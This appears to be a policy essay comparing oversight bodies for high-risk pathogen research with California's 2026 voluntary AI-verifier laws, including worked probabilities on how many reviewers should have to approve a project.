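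The board could be captured by the researchers it oversees. Six of its nine members would be scientists, and members could keep outside jobs, so they might sympathise with applicants who are also their colleagues. The bill treats taking part in high-risk research as a potential conflict of interest and lets the board remove a member over it. It also limits how many members can have worked for NIH's infectious-disease institute or certain security departments.

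The board could also become too cautious. If it approved a project that caused an outbreak, people would blame its members, but nobody would know which vaccine a rejected project might have produced. Regular audits should therefore examine its refusals as well as its approvals.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude the people who understand the experiments best, and strict enforcement could drive others out of the field. Many scientists still remember Thomas Butler, whom the US government prosecuted after he failed to account for 30 vials of plague bacteria in 2003. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told senators in 2024 that making this research too hard would leave the country "less prepared for the next emerging biological threat", as The American Conservative's article *Rand Paul* reported.

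Snyder and colleagues partly answer this by citing Canada, where regulators first help a laboratory correct a problem and revoke licences or prosecute only if that fails or the offence is serious. The proposed authority would also have a separate advisory office, so that asking a question wouldn't start an investigation.

They add that Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have more unified rules and still do a lot of science. In 2020 these countries each published between 1,234 and 2,623 biology and health papers per million people, compared with 874 in the United States. This is reasonable evidence that such rules don't ruin a country's biology research as a whole. It provides little evidence about their effect on pathogen research, which is a small part of the total.

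Switzerland also requires laboratories that do moderate- or high-risk work to carry 20 million francs of insurance against harm to people and property. This gives insurers a reason to care about safety, but the sum would cover very little of the damage from a pandemic.

On balance, it is better for an independent authority to judge projects than for funders to judge their own. The Scowcroft version has the better scope because it includes private research, while the Senate bill is clearer about who votes and by when. The advisory panel in the July 2026 policy is a step toward such an authority.

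### California's outside verifiers

California has chosen a different model for AI, based on outside assessment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework in which "independent verification organizations" assess AI systems and models, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The state will set requirements for these organizations' expertise, methods and independence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

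| | Scowcroft authority | Board in the Senate bill | California's verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk US biology, whoever pays | Federally funded high-risk biology | AI systems and models, voluntarily |
| Who judges | A government agency, with universities reviewing less dangerous work | Nine appointed members | Outside organisations that meet state standards |
| Can it stop research? | Yes | Only by blocking federal money | No |

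The California model spares the state from hiring a large staff of AI experts, who are expensive and scarce. Several verifiers could try different tests, and the better methods could spread.

But a company free to choose its verifier may choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments while taking fees from the banks that sold them. California's independence rules could prevent the worst conflicts, but a strict verifier can lose future work even if it has no other tie to the company. Having the state assign verifiers would help.

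A company can also avoid assessment by not volunteering. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, notes that tech trade associations opposed the bill. It also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called in June for compulsory outside tests of powerful models and for the power to block the release of unsafe ones. California's verifiers could run such tests, but making them compulsory would take another law.

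### How many reviewers should have to agree?

An American virologist with a risky project may need her university, her funder and an expert panel to approve it. Each extra approval requirement stops some dangerous projects, but also some good ones.

Suppose three reviewers work independently. Each blocks 10% of good projects and passes 20% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good projects blocked | Bad projects passed |
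|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 27% | 0.8% |
| A majority must approve | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Any one approval is enough | 0.1% | 48.8% |

If all three reviewers must approve, a good project has about a 73% chance of passing (0.9³) and a bad one has a 0.8% chance (0.2³). If any one approval is enough, as in the unilateralist's curse, a bad project is blocked only when all three reviewers reject it, which happens 51.2% of the time (0.8³).

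The best approval rule depends on how much harm it does to approve a bad project compared with blocking a good one. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposals are bad. Requiring all three approvals instead of a majority blocks about 22 more good projects and stops about one more bad one. That is worthwhile only if a bad project does more harm than losing about 23 good ones, which may well be true of an experiment that could start a pandemic but isn't true of most laboratory work.

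The share of proposals that are bad also matters. If only one proposal in 1,000 is bad, requiring all three approvals is worthwhile only if a bad project does about 2,500 times as much harm as losing a good one. So lawmakers should require unanimous approval only for a narrow class of work in which bad proposals are fairly common or could be catastrophic.

A larger panel can reduce both kinds of mistake. With the same error rates, nine independent members voting by majority, as in the Senate bill, would block about 0.1% of good projects and pass 2% of bad ones.

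But reviewers are rarely independent. Suppose one bad project in ten has a danger that none of the reviewers would recognise, because they all trained in the same field. Each reviewer still passes 20% of bad projects overall, but they make their other mistakes independently. If all three must approve, 10.1% of bad projects now get through instead of 0.8%, and the rule blocks 27% of good ones. Adding two more reviewers from the same field would block 41% of good projects and still let through at least 10% of bad ones.

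Adding someone likely to notice what the others miss would be much more useful. When synthetic biologists favoured building mirror bacteria in 2019, an immunologist might have asked how the body would detect them.
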